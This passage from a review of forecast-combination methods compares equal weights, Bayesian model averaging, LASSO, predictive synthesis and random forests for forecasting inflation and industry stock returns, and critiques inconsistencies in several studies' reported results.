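They present these coefficients as easier to interpret than principal components. But the groups' forecasts for output, employment, orders, credit and prices moved closely together throughout the test, and even more closely after 2008. When forecasts are this similar, different sets of coefficients can give almost the same combined forecast, so a shift in the coefficients from the labour market to prices may be weak evidence of what caused inflation.

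### Industry returns: equal weights come second

The table shows RMSEs, in per cent, for one-month-ahead forecasts of industry returns. The best group is the one with the lowest RMSE over the test, chosen in hindsight.

| Industry | Historical average | Best group | Equal weights | BMA | LASSO | Components | DRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer durables | 30.8 | 19.3 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 24.5 | 36.6 | 15.4 |
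| Consumer non-durables | 12.9 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| Manufacturing | 19.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Energy | 21.4 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| High technology | 28.9 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 12.1 |
| Health | 17.1 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Shops | 23.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 10.8 |
| Telecommunications | 15.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.2 |
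| Utilities | 26.1 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 17.8 | 19.0 | 9.8 |
| Other | 17.3 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 8.3 |

Equal weights beat LASSO in all ten industries. They also beat the best single group of predictors in every industry except high technology, where valuation ratios alone were slightly more accurate. The RMSE of DRS was between 4% and 15% lower than that of equal weights, compared with 30% lower for inflation one month ahead.

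Averaging worked better here partly because the groups were closer in accuracy. The worst group's RMSE was at most 1.7 times the best group's, compared with 3.3 times for inflation. The groups' errors were also less correlated, so more of them cancelled out. The RMSEs imply an average correlation of about 0.45 for consumer durables and high technology, compared with 0.6 for inflation.

BMA also did better on returns than on inflation. Its RMSE equaled the best group's in five industries, which suggests that it put nearly all its weight on that group, and was slightly lower in the other five. The valuation group was the most accurate in six industries. But picking the best group was usually less accurate than averaging all ten groups.

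The penalty in LASSO brought no clear benefit. The draft includes a model labelled "Full", presumably one regression on all the predictors. LASSO had a lower RMSE than this model in five industries, tied in one and did worse in four. If the full regression's coefficients drift over time, as those in the group regressions do, that flexibility may have offset its extra estimation error.

In the table, LASSO beats the historical average in all ten industries and principal components beat it in seven, but the accompanying text describes both methods as less accurate than the historical average in all ten.

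### Density scores that can't be right

For inflation, most of the one-month density scores were close to what the RMSEs implied, but the printed scores for returns fail much simpler checks. In high technology, BMA and the valuation group have the same RMSE, but their density scores are −849 and −18. BMA's weights follow Bayes' rule, so its total score can't be worse than the worst group's, which in high technology is −135. The printed BMA score falls below this limit in every industry.

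In all ten industries, equal weights score worse than the average of their components, which contradicts the earlier rule that a mixture can't do so. In consumer durables, for example, the ten groups average −81, while equal weights score −147.

Bianchi and McAlinn write that equal weights and BMA generally produced better densities than the single groups, and that LASSO produced much worse ones. That is plausible, and mislabelled columns could explain part of the conflict with the printed scores. But swapping the labels of the competing methods can't explain all of it, because in consumer non-durables the single groups average −70 and no competing method scores that well. The printed density scores for returns therefore can't be used to rank equal weights, BMA and LASSO.

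### A no-change forecast might have beaten DRS on returns

The errors are large enough to support the earlier suspicion that the target is a twelve-month return. The historical average had an RMSE of 12.9% to 30.8%, which is normal for annual stock returns but would be extraordinarily high for monthly ones.

The historical average's RMSE gives a rough estimate of what a no-change forecast's would have been. If monthly returns are uncorrelated, the no-change forecast's RMSE is √(2/12), or 41%, of the historical average's. The ratio falls to 29% for a forecast that uses the eleven known monthly returns and an average return for the twelfth. In consumer durables, the no-change forecast would have an RMSE of 12.6%, compared with 15.4% for DRS.

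| Industry | Historical average | DRS | No change, estimated | Eleven known months plus an average one, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer durables | 30.8 | 15.4 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| Consumer non-durables | 12.9 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| High technology | 28.9 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Utilities | 26.1 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 7.5 |

By this estimate, the no-change forecast beats DRS in every industry except utilities, and the forecast in the last column beats DRS in all ten. Correlation between monthly returns would change the figures somewhat, but only substantial correlation could reverse the result in most industries.

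The same overlap explains why the forecasts look so good. DRS has an out-of-sample R-squared of 69% to 86% against the historical average, far above anything plausible for monthly returns. Valuation ratios probably did well because they contain the current share price, which reflects how the past eleven months turned out. The correlation of 0.45 between the groups' errors also suggests that the target was mostly known in advance. If nearly all of it had been new, every group's forecasts would have missed the same surprise and their errors would have been almost identical.

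These results are therefore poor evidence that any of the methods can predict stock returns. Equal weights extracted the known part of the return better than LASSO or principal components did, but a forecaster who had last month's annual return would not have needed any of these methods.

### What the forecasts were worth to an investor

Bianchi and McAlinn also calculate what each method's forecasts would have been worth to an investor in each industry's stocks. The table shows how far each method's certainty equivalent is above or below that of DRS, as a range across the ten industries.

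| Method | No limit on positions | No short sales |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | −21.6% to −8.4% | −7.0% to −3.1% |
| Equal weights | −12.5% to +1.6% | −1.6% to −0.4% |
| BMA | −84.0% to +5.5% | −0.9% to +0.3% |
| LASSO | −99.0% to −16.3% | −4.2% to −1.7% |
| Principal components | −99.6% to −36.1% | −2.9% to −0.5% |

Without limits, a single disastrous month can determine the result. Suppose an investor breaks even in 179 months and loses 90% in one. With the assumed risk aversion of 5, that one month lowers the certainty equivalent by about 64%. A density that is too narrow leads to this kind of loss because an investor who feels almost certain of a gain will borrow heavily to buy. This may explain why, in every industry, LASSO was worth less to the unrestricted investor than the historical average even though it was more accurate.

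The ban on short sales keeps the share of wealth in stocks between zero and one, which removes most of these differences. Under the ban, BMA comes within one percentage point of DRS in all ten industries and beats it in energy. BMA also beats equal weights in seven industries, even though equal weights had the lower RMSE in nine.

A second measure in the draft is supposed to show certainty equivalents month by month. For each month, it divides the utility of a method's wealth by the utility of the wealth from DRS, then raises the result to the power 1/(1 − γ). With power utility, this simplifies to

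W(method)/W(DRS) − 1

Risk aversion cancels out, leaving only the difference in wealth, so the measure doesn't penalize risk within a month. On this measure, LASSO does better than equal weights in all ten industries when positions are unlimited, the reverse of the result over the whole test. Large bets that pay off in most months and fail badly in a few would produce this pattern.

The overlap is an even bigger problem for the investor than for the forecaster. The formula for wealth uses the same return that the methods forecast. If the methods forecast a twelve-month return, the investor chooses a portfolio after seeing eleven of the months and then earns the return on all twelve. Nobody could trade that way, so these figures don't show what an investor would have earned with any of the methods.

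### Later work on the same kind of synthesis

Takanashi and McAlinn offer a theoretical reason why a synthesis like DRS might beat an ordinary weighted average. An average with fixed or BMA weights has no intercept, so if the target drifts for reasons that none of the models captures, its possible loss has no upper limit. Synthesis has a moving intercept that follows the drift. They prove that, under their assumptions, synthesis has the smallest possible worst-case loss, measured by the Kullback-Leibler distance.

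Takanashi and McAlinn also simulated 100 histories in which two models each used two of the four relevant predictors. Both models used one of the predictors, and neither used another. After 300 forecasts, the mean squared error of synthesis was 38% of that of equal weights, while BMA did no better than equal weights.

The four predictors together contribute a variance of only about 0.0004 to the target in this simulation, while the drift in the true intercept reaches a variance of about 0.03 by the end. Equal weights with a moving intercept might therefore have done almost as well as the full synthesis, but the simulation doesn't include that method. The reported errors are also too small for the stated design. Random noise alone should contribute about 0.01 to the mean squared error, but the reported figure for synthesis is 0.0014, so the description or the results must contain a mistake.

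Unrestricted coefficients are harder to estimate when there are many forecasts. The Bank of Canada's *C11*, a listing of research on Bayesian analysis, summarizes a study that used predictive synthesis to combine many density forecasts. The versions that performed best used priors that shrink most coefficients heavily and leave only a few forecasts in the combination.

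## Which methods have forecast inflation best?

Bianchi and McAlinn's inflation test left out the no-change forecast, which inflation models have often failed to beat. In 2001 the economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian compared it with Phillips curves, which forecast inflation from unemployment or another measure of spare capacity in the economy. In one-year-ahead US forecasts over the previous 15 years, no Phillips curve was more accurate than assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. Wright cites later work showing that this result depends heavily on the period and the price index.

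Stock and Watson tested many more predictors in the G7 economies. Each of their models used one predictor and past inflation. Most had a larger RMSE than an autoregression, and a predictor that helped in one period usually helped little or not at all in another. The plain average of all the forecasts did well across countries and periods. A new method should therefore beat both a no-change forecast and a plain average, but several of the best-known studies include only one of these benchmarks.

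### Why recent inflation is such a good forecast

In 2007 Stock and Watson proposed a model in which quarterly inflation is the sum of a trend and temporary noise:

inflation(t) = trend(t) + noise(t)

trend(t) = trend(t−1) + shock(t)

Only the trend lasts, so the forecast for every future quarter is the current estimate of the trend. Let q be the variance of the trend shocks divided by the variance of the noise. If q is constant, a surprise of one percentage point in the latest quarter eventually comes to raise the forecast by

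K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

With q = 1, K is 0.62 and the forecast follows recent inflation closely. With q = 0.04, K is 0.18 and the forecast is close to an average over several years. Stock and Watson let both variances change over time and found that temporary noise had become more important since the mid-1980s. Later studies often use this trend model as a benchmark because it needs only past inflation data and is hard to beat.

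### Bayesian weights against equal weights

Wright wanted a method that would beat the simple average of the forecasts. The quarterly data run from 1960 to mid-2003 and cover four US price indexes and 93 predictors. Each model uses one predictor and past inflation to forecast inflation over the next one to eight quarters. The forecasts begin in 1971. Unlike the annual inflation that Bianchi and McAlinn forecast, Wright's target includes no months that the forecaster already knows.

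The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts four quarters ahead, relative to those of an autoregression. A larger φ makes the Bayesian weights depend more on how well each model has fitted the data.

| Price index | Equal weights | BMA, φ = 2 | BMA, φ = 5 | BMA, φ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices (CPI) | 0.800 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.705 |
| CPI without food and energy | 0.809 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.710 |
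| GDP deflator | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.753 |
| Consumer spending (PCE) deflator | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

For the CPI, equal weights reduced the mean squared error by 20% and BMA with φ = 5 reduced it by 25.5%. BMA's RMSE was only 3.5% lower than that of equal weights.

The choice of prior also matters. Four quarters ahead, φ = 20 gave the largest gains. But one quarter ahead, for the CPI without food and energy, its mean squared error was 4.6% higher than the autoregression's, while that of equal weights was 3.8% lower. Wright calls the results for φ = 20 "a bit erratic" and prefers 2 or 5, but chose these values after seeing how every value had performed. Wright suggests that a forecaster could instead pick φ at each date from past performance, but doesn't test this.

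Wright also counted how often BMA came closer to the outcome than equal weights did. Because annual forecasts made in successive quarters overlap, BMA had to be closer about 64% of the time at the four-quarter horizon for the difference to be significant at the 10% level. BMA generally passed this test at horizons of three quarters or more when φ was 5 or less.

BMA beat equal weights both before and after 1987, and the gains over the autoregression were often much larger in the later period. For the CPI without food and energy, BMA with φ = 5 halved the mean squared error four quarters ahead. The choice of benchmark probably explains part of these gains. An autoregression estimated on data going back to 1960 pulls its forecasts towards an average that includes the 1970s, so it tends to forecast too high once inflation has settled lower. A no-change forecast wouldn't have had this problem,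 but Wright didn't include one.

The 93 predictors include many series that statistical agencies later revised. Wright repeated the test with only the 23 predictors based on asset prices, which are available immediately and aren't revised. Four quarters ahead, equal weights then reduced the mean squared error for the CPI by 10%, compared with 20% for the full set, and BMA with φ = 5 reduced it by 11.7%, compared with 25.5%. With φ = 20, BMA did worse than equal weights. These results show that most of BMA's advantage came from data a forecaster would have seen only in an earlier version. They don't prove that revisions improved the full set's results, since the other 70 predictors may contain useful information that asset prices lack.

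The published version, *Forecasting US inflation by Bayesian model averaging* (Wright, 2009), states the main conclusion slightly more cautiously. According to its abstract, BMA is "generally" more accurate than equal weights across several measures of inflation and parts of the sample.

### Real-time data and changing relationships

Koop and Korobilis's dynamic model averaging, which lets each model's coefficients change over time, forecast quarterly US inflation better than conventional BMA. In a Bank of England study of UK inflation, Kapetanios, Labhard and Price found that weights based on the Akaike criterion could be a powerful alternative to BMA and factor models. Neither result establishes how well BMA performs with the data forecasters had at the time.

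Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo (2009), in *Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World*, tested this with the original data vintages. They averaged over all 524,288 combinations of 15 predictors, including surveys of expected inflation, and four past values of inflation. In the most flexible versions, each coefficient stays constant until a break occurs, then moves by a random amount. The error variance can also break. The method estimates how often breaks happen from the data, so it can allow for a sudden change without assuming that the coefficients and variance are always drifting.

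The table shows RMSEs for quarterly inflation one year ahead, relative to the trend model. Values below one mean that a method beat it.

| Method | PCE, 1980–2011 | PCE, 1985–2011 | GDP deflator, 1980–2011 | GDP deflator, 1985–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMA, no breaks | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.63 | 1.19 |
| BMA, breaks in variance | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| BMA, breaks in coefficients and variance | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
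| Most probable single model, same breaks | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Average of the last four quarters | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Autoregression | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Ridge | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.28 |

BMA without breaks did worse than the autoregression in all four columns, the reverse of Wright's result. The two studies differ in their data vintages, candidate models, priors and years, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. In this test, though, allowing for breaks clearly helped after 1985, reducing BMA's RMSE by 22% for the PCE deflator and 29% for the GDP deflator.

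Averaging was also better than using only the most probable model. With breaks in both places, the single model's RMSE was 14% higher than the model average's for the PCE deflator after 1985, and 49% higher for the GDP deflator.

BMA looks less impressive against simple forecasts. Over the full period from 1980, the best BMA version in the table only matched the trend model one year ahead. After 1985 it did better, but the improvement was significant only at the 10% level. For the GDP deflator, the average of the last four quarters was almost as accurate, at 0.88 compared with 0.85. Ridge did badly, but Groen and colleagues gave it one fixed penalty for the whole test, so this is weak evidence against ridge in general.

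BMA had a clearer advantage in density forecasts. Groen and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome and is less sensitive to a single extreme miss than the log predictive score. In one-year-ahead forecasts of the PCE deflator after 1985, a version with coefficients and variance that drift every quarter scored 22% better than the trend model, though its RMSE was only 7% lower. Several versions were especially good at estimating the risk of unusually low inflation, which matters to a central bank worried about deflation.

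### Where simple models and surveys do better

Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, compared five kinds of model on US data: models that use only a variable's own past or a few extra series, two kinds of factor model, other methods for many predictors, and forecast combinations. Combinations and methods with many predictors worked best for industrial production and employment. For changes in CPI inflation, with or without food and energy, an ARMA(1,1) model, which uses one past value and one past forecast error, forecast better than both. Models with many predictors also did worse than the autoregressive benchmark.

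Leroux and colleagues suggest that changes in inflation may have little to do with the available predictors, in which case a large model mostly fits noise. Stock and Watson's trend model suggests another reason. It implies that

change in inflation(t) = shock(t) + noise(t) − noise(t−1)

A temporary rise in one month therefore tends to reverse in the next. If the variances are constant, an ARMA model can describe this pattern exactly with one coefficient on the last forecast error, while an autoregression needs many past changes. With K = 0.18, the change twelve months earlier still has a coefficient of −0.09. Leroux and colleagues choose the number of lags with BIC, which tends to drop lags with such small coefficients. The ARMA model's success may therefore come partly from making better use of past inflation, not only from the weakness of other predictors.

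In a 2013 review, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared a large set of models with the judgement of professional forecasters, as recorded in surveys. The survey forecasts were more accurate, often by a wide margin. Faust and Wright also tried a simple rule that starts at the survey's estimate for the current quarter and moves smoothly to its long-run forecast. If forecasters put current inflation at 4% and long-run inflation at 2%, the rule predicts a gradual decline from 4% to 2%. The rule did about as well as the models or better.

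Professional forecasters know about petrol prices, tax changes and announcements that a monthly dataset captures late or not at all. A survey average also combines many forecasters' models and judgement. Comparing statistical methods only with one another can therefore make the best one look more useful than it would be to a central bank that already reads the surveys.

### Random forests

Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021) that nonlinear methods could beat the usual benchmarks. Their best method was the random forest, which averages the forecasts of many regression trees, each fitted to a different random resample of the data. A tree might first separate months with inflation above and below 0.3%, then divide each group by the unemployment rate. Its forecast is the average inflation that followed past months in the same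 final group as the current month.

A random forest is itself an equal-weighted combination, but of nonlinear models, its trees. Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, adapt a variant that gives the trees unequal and sometimes negative weights.

Medeiros and colleagues used 122 monthly series from FRED-MD to forecast US inflation from 1990 to 2015. They forecast inflation for each of the next twelve months and for the whole year. The table shows RMSEs for the CPI relative to the no-change forecast, averaged over these 13 targets.

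| Method | 1990–2015 | 1990–2000 | 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.834 | 0.871 | 0.828 |
| Trend model | 0.815 | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| LASSO | 0.780 | 0.879 | 0.762 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.773 |
| Ridge | 0.762 | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| Principal components | 0.835 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| Equal weights across methods | 0.769 | 0.820 | 0.761 |
| Random forest | 0.737 | 0.793 | 0.728 |

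Over the whole period, the random forest had an RMSE about 10% lower than the trend model, 6% lower than LASSO and 4% lower than equal weights. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that combining the methods brought no significant improvement because the methods produced similar forecasts. Yet equal weights beat LASSO and principal components in all three columns without anyone having to choose a method. Ridge also did slightly better than LASSO, which fits the evidence that inflation depends a little on each of many predictors.

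Medeiros and colleagues separated the random forest's choice of predictors from its nonlinearity to find out why it forecast best. They used the predictors selected by the forest in an ordinary linear regression, and those selected by adaptive LASSO in a random forest. Both hybrids beat the full forest one month ahead. The full forest was usually better at longer horizons, so both its predictors and its nonlinearity seem to have helped. The forest relied most on prices, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing.

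The gains over the no-change forecast may partly reflect that forecast's noise. For a single month's inflation, it repeats the rate from one earlier month, including the noise. If inflation in the two months is uncorrelated, the difference between them has twice the variance of either. A constant forecast at the average rate would then have an RMSE of 1/√2, or 71%, of the no-change forecast's.

The inflation data were close to this case. Medeiros and colleagues report autocorrelations for 1990 to 2015 that imply an average of only about 0.01 at gaps of two to 36 months. If the correlation at each gap is near that average, a constant forecast of 2.4% a year would have scored about 0.71 at horizons of two to twelve months, compared with the random forest's average of 0.725. One month ahead, where the correlation was 0.415, the constant forecast would have scored about 0.92, while the random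 forest scored 0.84.

The constant was chosen with hindsight, since nobody in 1990 knew that inflation would average 2.4%. But the estimate suggests that beyond one month, the forest mainly avoided overreacting to noise and did little to predict how inflation would differ from its average. The forest did better at forecasting inflation over the whole coming year, with an RMSE 0.77 times that of the no-change forecast, compared with 0.91 for the trend model and 1.22 for the autoregression. Like the autoregression, principal components were less accurate than the no-change forecast.

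Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, repeated the study and confirmed its main results. They then added methods, Canadian and UK data, and US data up to October 2022. In these wider tests, other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate. The random forest's forecasts for 2020 to 2022 were disappointing. A model with changing volatility did better, as did some versions of gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors.

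The forest probably failed partly because its forecast is always a weighted average of past inflation rates. If most of the data come from calm decades, the forecast tends to stay near the rates of those decades, and it can never exceed the highest rate in the data.

Trees are also inefficient when the true relationship is a straight line, because they approximate it with many small steps. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) describes it as a familiar experience to see random forests lose badly to an autoregression with four lags. At each step of boosting, the paper's method chooses between a small tree and a one-predictor linear regression. In quarterly US tests from 2007 to 2019, the method's largest gains over an autoregression were for unemployment and industrial production, not inflation. After the pandemic, the linear part made several forecasts of real activity worse because it pointed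 to a recession that did not happen.

### After the inflation surge of 2021

The inflation surge severely tested every approach. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares actual US inflation in 2021 with forecasts from surveys and official institutions, averaged over the year.

| Source | Average for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Actual CPI inflation, annualized monthly rate | 6.93% |
| Cleveland Fed's daily estimate | 4.49% |
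| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3.89% |
| Federal Reserve policymakers (PCE inflation) | 3.83% |
| Blue Chip survey | 3.37% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2.65% |

These sources can't be ranked from the table because their targets and publication dates differ. But most updated their figures during the year and still fell far short. Using the surveys that had beaten the models in Faust and Wright's comparison would have done little to avoid such errors this time.

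Stevanović then forecasts all twelve months of 2021 from what was known in December 2020. An ARMA(1,1) model estimated on data from 1960 gives a nearly flat forecast of about 3.5%. Stevanović blames the forecast's error more on the data than on the form of the model. Calm months far outnumber months of high inflation in the sample, so the estimated coefficients mostly reflect calm periods. Averaging several models estimated on the same data wouldn't have helped much, because their errors would all have been in the same direction.

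Stevanović proposes correcting the 2021 forecasts by adding the errors that the same kind of model made between February 1978 and January 1979, when inflation was also rising. The average forecast then becomes 6.83%, almost exactly right. Estimating the model only on data from 1973 to 1980 also brings the forecast much closer to actual inflation.

Such a close match is partly luck, and the method depends on choosing the right episode. Stevanović argues that the signs were visible by December 2020 and reports having made a similar forecast in May 2021. But the New York Fed only began publishing one of those signs, an index of supply-chain pressure, in January 2022, although many of the underlying data were available earlier. A forecaster who applied the same correction after every rise in oil prices would also have predicted inflation surges that never happened, as in late 2008.

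No method has clearly taken the lead since then. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) reports that no-change forecasts did surprisingly well in US and euro area tests against Bayesian vector autoregressions, a factor model and a type of random forest. *Inflation in Croatia* compares ten models before and after March 2020 and finds that none wins consistently, though tree-based methods do best under some conditions. The evidence for a fixed ranking is weak, which strengthens the case for methods that can change which model they rely on.

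Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for such methods in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*. They forecast UK inflation one to 24 months ahead using the individual shop prices behind the official index, with data from 1996 to 2024. For each month and category of goods, they record the share of prices that didn't change and the distribution of those that did. They then use gradient-boosted trees to forecast inflation from these figures. They make a second forecast by applying the same method to macroeconomic predictors, and a third using only past inflation.

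Chen and colleagues combine the three with an algorithm called Fixed Share. After each outcome, it reduces the weights of forecasts with large errors, then takes a small share of the total weight and divides it equally among them all. If that share is 5%, no forecast's weight can fall below about 1.7%. A forecast that has been inaccurate for years can therefore regain influence quickly, much as it can in dynamic model averaging. Fixed Share needs only the forecast errors, so it also works with methods that don't produce a probability density.

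Before 2020, the forecast from past inflation alone was more accurate than the shop-price forecast at every horizon. After 2020, the shop-price forecast was more accurate at nearly every horizon, with the largest gains at long ones. The combination gave most weight to past inflation before 2020, then shifted weight towards shop prices, whose weight peaked in 2023. It was roughly as accurate as the forecast from past inflation before 2020 and had a lower mean absolute error at all 24 horizons afterwards. Adding shop prices to a combination of the other two forecasts significantly improved accuracy, but only after 2020.

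The weights use only information available at the time, but the decision to include shop prices may rely on later data. Chen and colleagues base that decision on a test of whether one forecast beat another during at least one stretch of time, and they appear to run the test on the full sample. A forecaster in 2019 would have had little reason to include the shop-price forecast, which had lost at every horizon so far. The period after 2020 is also short. Even the five years from 2020 to 2024 contain only two and a half separate 24-month spans, so winning at all 24 horizons is much weaker evidence than winning 24 independent tests.

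## Which methods have predicted industry and market stock returns?

Recent inflation helps forecast inflation, but last month's stock return is of very little use in forecasting next month's. Return forecasts therefore depend on other, weak predictors, and Welch and Goyal found that many popular ones couldn't consistently beat the historical average return. David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou showed in 2010 that a plain average of the forecasts from such predictors did beat it. Many later studies have tried to improve on this average forecast or to apply the same idea to industry returns.

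### Weak predictors and their average

Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2012), in *Complete Subset Regressions*, forecast the quarterly US equity premium from 1965 to 2010 with twelve predictors from the Welch and Goyal dataset. Used alone, seven of the twelve predicted less accurately than the historical average. The best predictor, the ratio of investment to capital, had an out-of-sample R-squared of 2.28%, and the mean R-squared of the twelve was −0.74%. The equal-weighted average of the twelve forecasts had an R-squared of 2.99%, higher than that of any single predictor.

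An exact identity accounts for the difference:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

The last term is 3.7% of the benchmark's squared error here, so a typical forecast was about 1.6 percentage points a quarter away from the average of the twelve. The predictors are too weak to justify such large differences. Most of the gap is probably estimation error, and averaging cancels much of it.

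Monthly data show the same pattern. *How Predictable Are Components of the Aggregate Market Portfolio?* (Kong, Rapach and colleagues, 2009) tested 14 predictors of whole-market returns from 1966 to 2004. Only the forecast based on long-term government bond returns was significantly more accurate than the historical average, with an R-squared of 0.28%. The average of the 14 forecasts had an R-squared of 1.09%, and an investor who used it would have had a Sharpe ratio 27% higher than one who used the historical average.

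New predictors have not made individual forecasts much more reliable. When Goyal, Welch and Zafirov re-tested 29 variables from later papers, more than a third were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. They mainly tested variables one at a time, so their results don't show whether averaging forecasts still works. Huang and Lee's results give reason for caution about averaging, since their average did much better in forecasts from 1969 than in forecasts from 1980.

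### Averaging every model of the same size

Averaging one-predictor regressions shrinks the coefficients heavily. Elliott and colleagues wanted a method that could shrink them less, so they used complete subset regression, which fits every possible model with exactly k of the K predictors and gives all the forecasts equal weight. With twelve predictors, k = 1 is the plain average that Rapach, Strauss and Zhou used, k = 2 averages 66 models, and k = 12 is a single regression on all the predictors.

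Each predictor appears in a share k/K of the models, so if the predictors are uncorrelated, the method multiplies each least-squares coefficient by k/K. The table shows this multiplier beside the actual results. The last column is the annual gain in certainty equivalent return over the historical average, for an investor with risk aversion of 3 who can put between 0% and 150% of wealth in stocks.

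| Predictors in each model | Models | Multiplier if uncorrelated | R-squared | Gain for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 2.99% | 1.36% |
| 2 | 66 | 0.17 | 4.10% | 1.98% |
| 3 | 220 | 0.25 | 3.92% | 2.09% |
| 4 | 495 | 0.33 | 2.99% | 1.90% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.50 | 0.07% | 1.20% |
| 9 | 220 | 0.75 | −6.10% | −0.14% |
| 12 | 1 | 1.00 | −16.95% | −2.70% |

Correlation between the predictors changes the multipliers. If all twelve have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging models with one predictor each keeps 54% of the coefficient on the movement that all the predictors share, and 4% of the coefficients on differences between the predictors. With two predictors per model, the figures are 72% and 12%, so the method still favours the shared movement, but less strongly.

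Weighting the models within each subset by how well they had fitted the data made almost no difference. For k = 2, the R-squared was 4.14% with those weights and 4.10% with equal weights.

A forecaster in 1965 wouldn't have known that two or three predictors per model would work best. Elliott and colleagues therefore also chose each method's setting at every date based on past performance. Those forecasts start in 1970.

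| Method | R-squared, best setting in hindsight, from 1965 | R-squared, setting chosen from past data, from 1970 | Investor's gain, chosen from past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete subsets | 4.10% | 1.52% | 1.29% |
| Ridge | 2.79% | 0.70% | 1.09% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.88% | −1.57% | 0.54% |
| Bagging | 1.73% | 0.33% | 0.71% |
| Elastic net | 0.22% | −4.65% | −0.59% |
| LASSO | 0.07% | −2.14% | −0.12% |
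| One predictor | 2.28% | −9.81% | −2.44% |

LASSO was close to useless even with the best penalty, as expected if all the signals are weak. Picking the single predictor with the best record did far worse than any method that combined forecasts or shrank coefficients.

The lead of complete subsets over ridge is less certain. In simulations by Elliott and colleagues, the R-squared of the best versions of the two methods never differed by more than about 0.3 percentage points. In the stock data, ridge did best with the heaviest penalty they tried, and R-squared was still rising at that point, so a heavier penalty might have closed some of the gap. Bayesian model averaging also did best with the strongest shrinkage they tried, a g-prior with φ = 1.

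It is also unclear whether choosing k from past data beats setting it to one. The rule always chose two or three, so the drop from about 4% to 1.5% probably comes mostly from leaving out 1965 to 1969, not from bad choices of k. The plain average may have lost a similar amount, but the article doesn't report its score for the period starting in 1970. A table labelled as covering that period repeats the figures for the period starting in 1965.

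### When are equal weights the best weights?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, propose a test of whether a forecaster should bother to estimate weights. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and ι a column of ones. Equal weights minimize the error variance exactly when

Σι = δι

for some number δ. In words, every row of the matrix must have the same sum. Each row sum is proportional to the covariance between one forecast's error and the error of the plain average, so no forecast may contribute more than another to the average's error.

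Equal weights are optimal for two forecasts only if they are equally accurate, but three or more forecasts can differ in accuracy. Suppose three forecasts have error variances of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The covariance is 0.7 between the errors of the first and second, 0.5 between the first and third, and 0.3 between the second and third. Each row of the error covariance matrix sums to 2.2, so equal weights are optimal. The least accurate forecast gets the same weight as the others because its errors have less in common with theirs.

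Real data never satisfy the condition exactly, so Feng and colleagues measure how close the data come by comparing ι′Σι/n, the average row sum of Σ, with the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The two were very close for forecasts one to six months ahead and further apart at one and two years.

This comparison can be misleading for stock returns. In the earlier example with error variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the better forecast was 0.64, with or without a common surprise of variance 9. Adding the surprise raises the average row sum from 1.62 to 19.62 and the largest eigenvalue from 1.69 to 19.62, so equal weights then look nearly optimal even though the best weights haven't changed. A close match therefore shows only that better weights could remove just a small share of the total error, which is a good reason not to estimate them from a short record.

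Feng and colleagues also propose blending the two kinds of weights. Their method estimates the best weights in a training period, then uses a later validation period to choose how far to move them towards equal weights. They test it on the US equity premium from January 2007 to August 2019 with 13 predictors. The table shows out-of-sample R-squared for one version of the test.

| Method | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
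|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of equal and estimated weights | 5.4% | 16.4% | 31.0% |
| Equal weights | −0.3% | 16.8% | 35.5% |
| Estimated weights | −19.8% | 42.3% | 65.9% |
| LASSO | −7.2% | 13.5% | −31.7% |
| Ridge | −6.0% | −45.3% | −57.6% |
| Elastic net | −8.1% | 17.7% | −33.5% |
| First principal component | −2.6% | 9.2% | 36.5% |
| First three components | −8.2% | −0.5% | 35.0% |

Only the blend beat the historical average one month ahead, but its training period is 12 months. It has thirteen weights that must sum to one, so twelve can be chosen freely, which is enough to fit twelve months of errors perfectly. When Feng and colleagues lengthened the training period to 18, 24 or 30 months, the R-squared fell from 5.4% to about 1%. More data should improve the weights, so luck probably explains much of the 5.4%.

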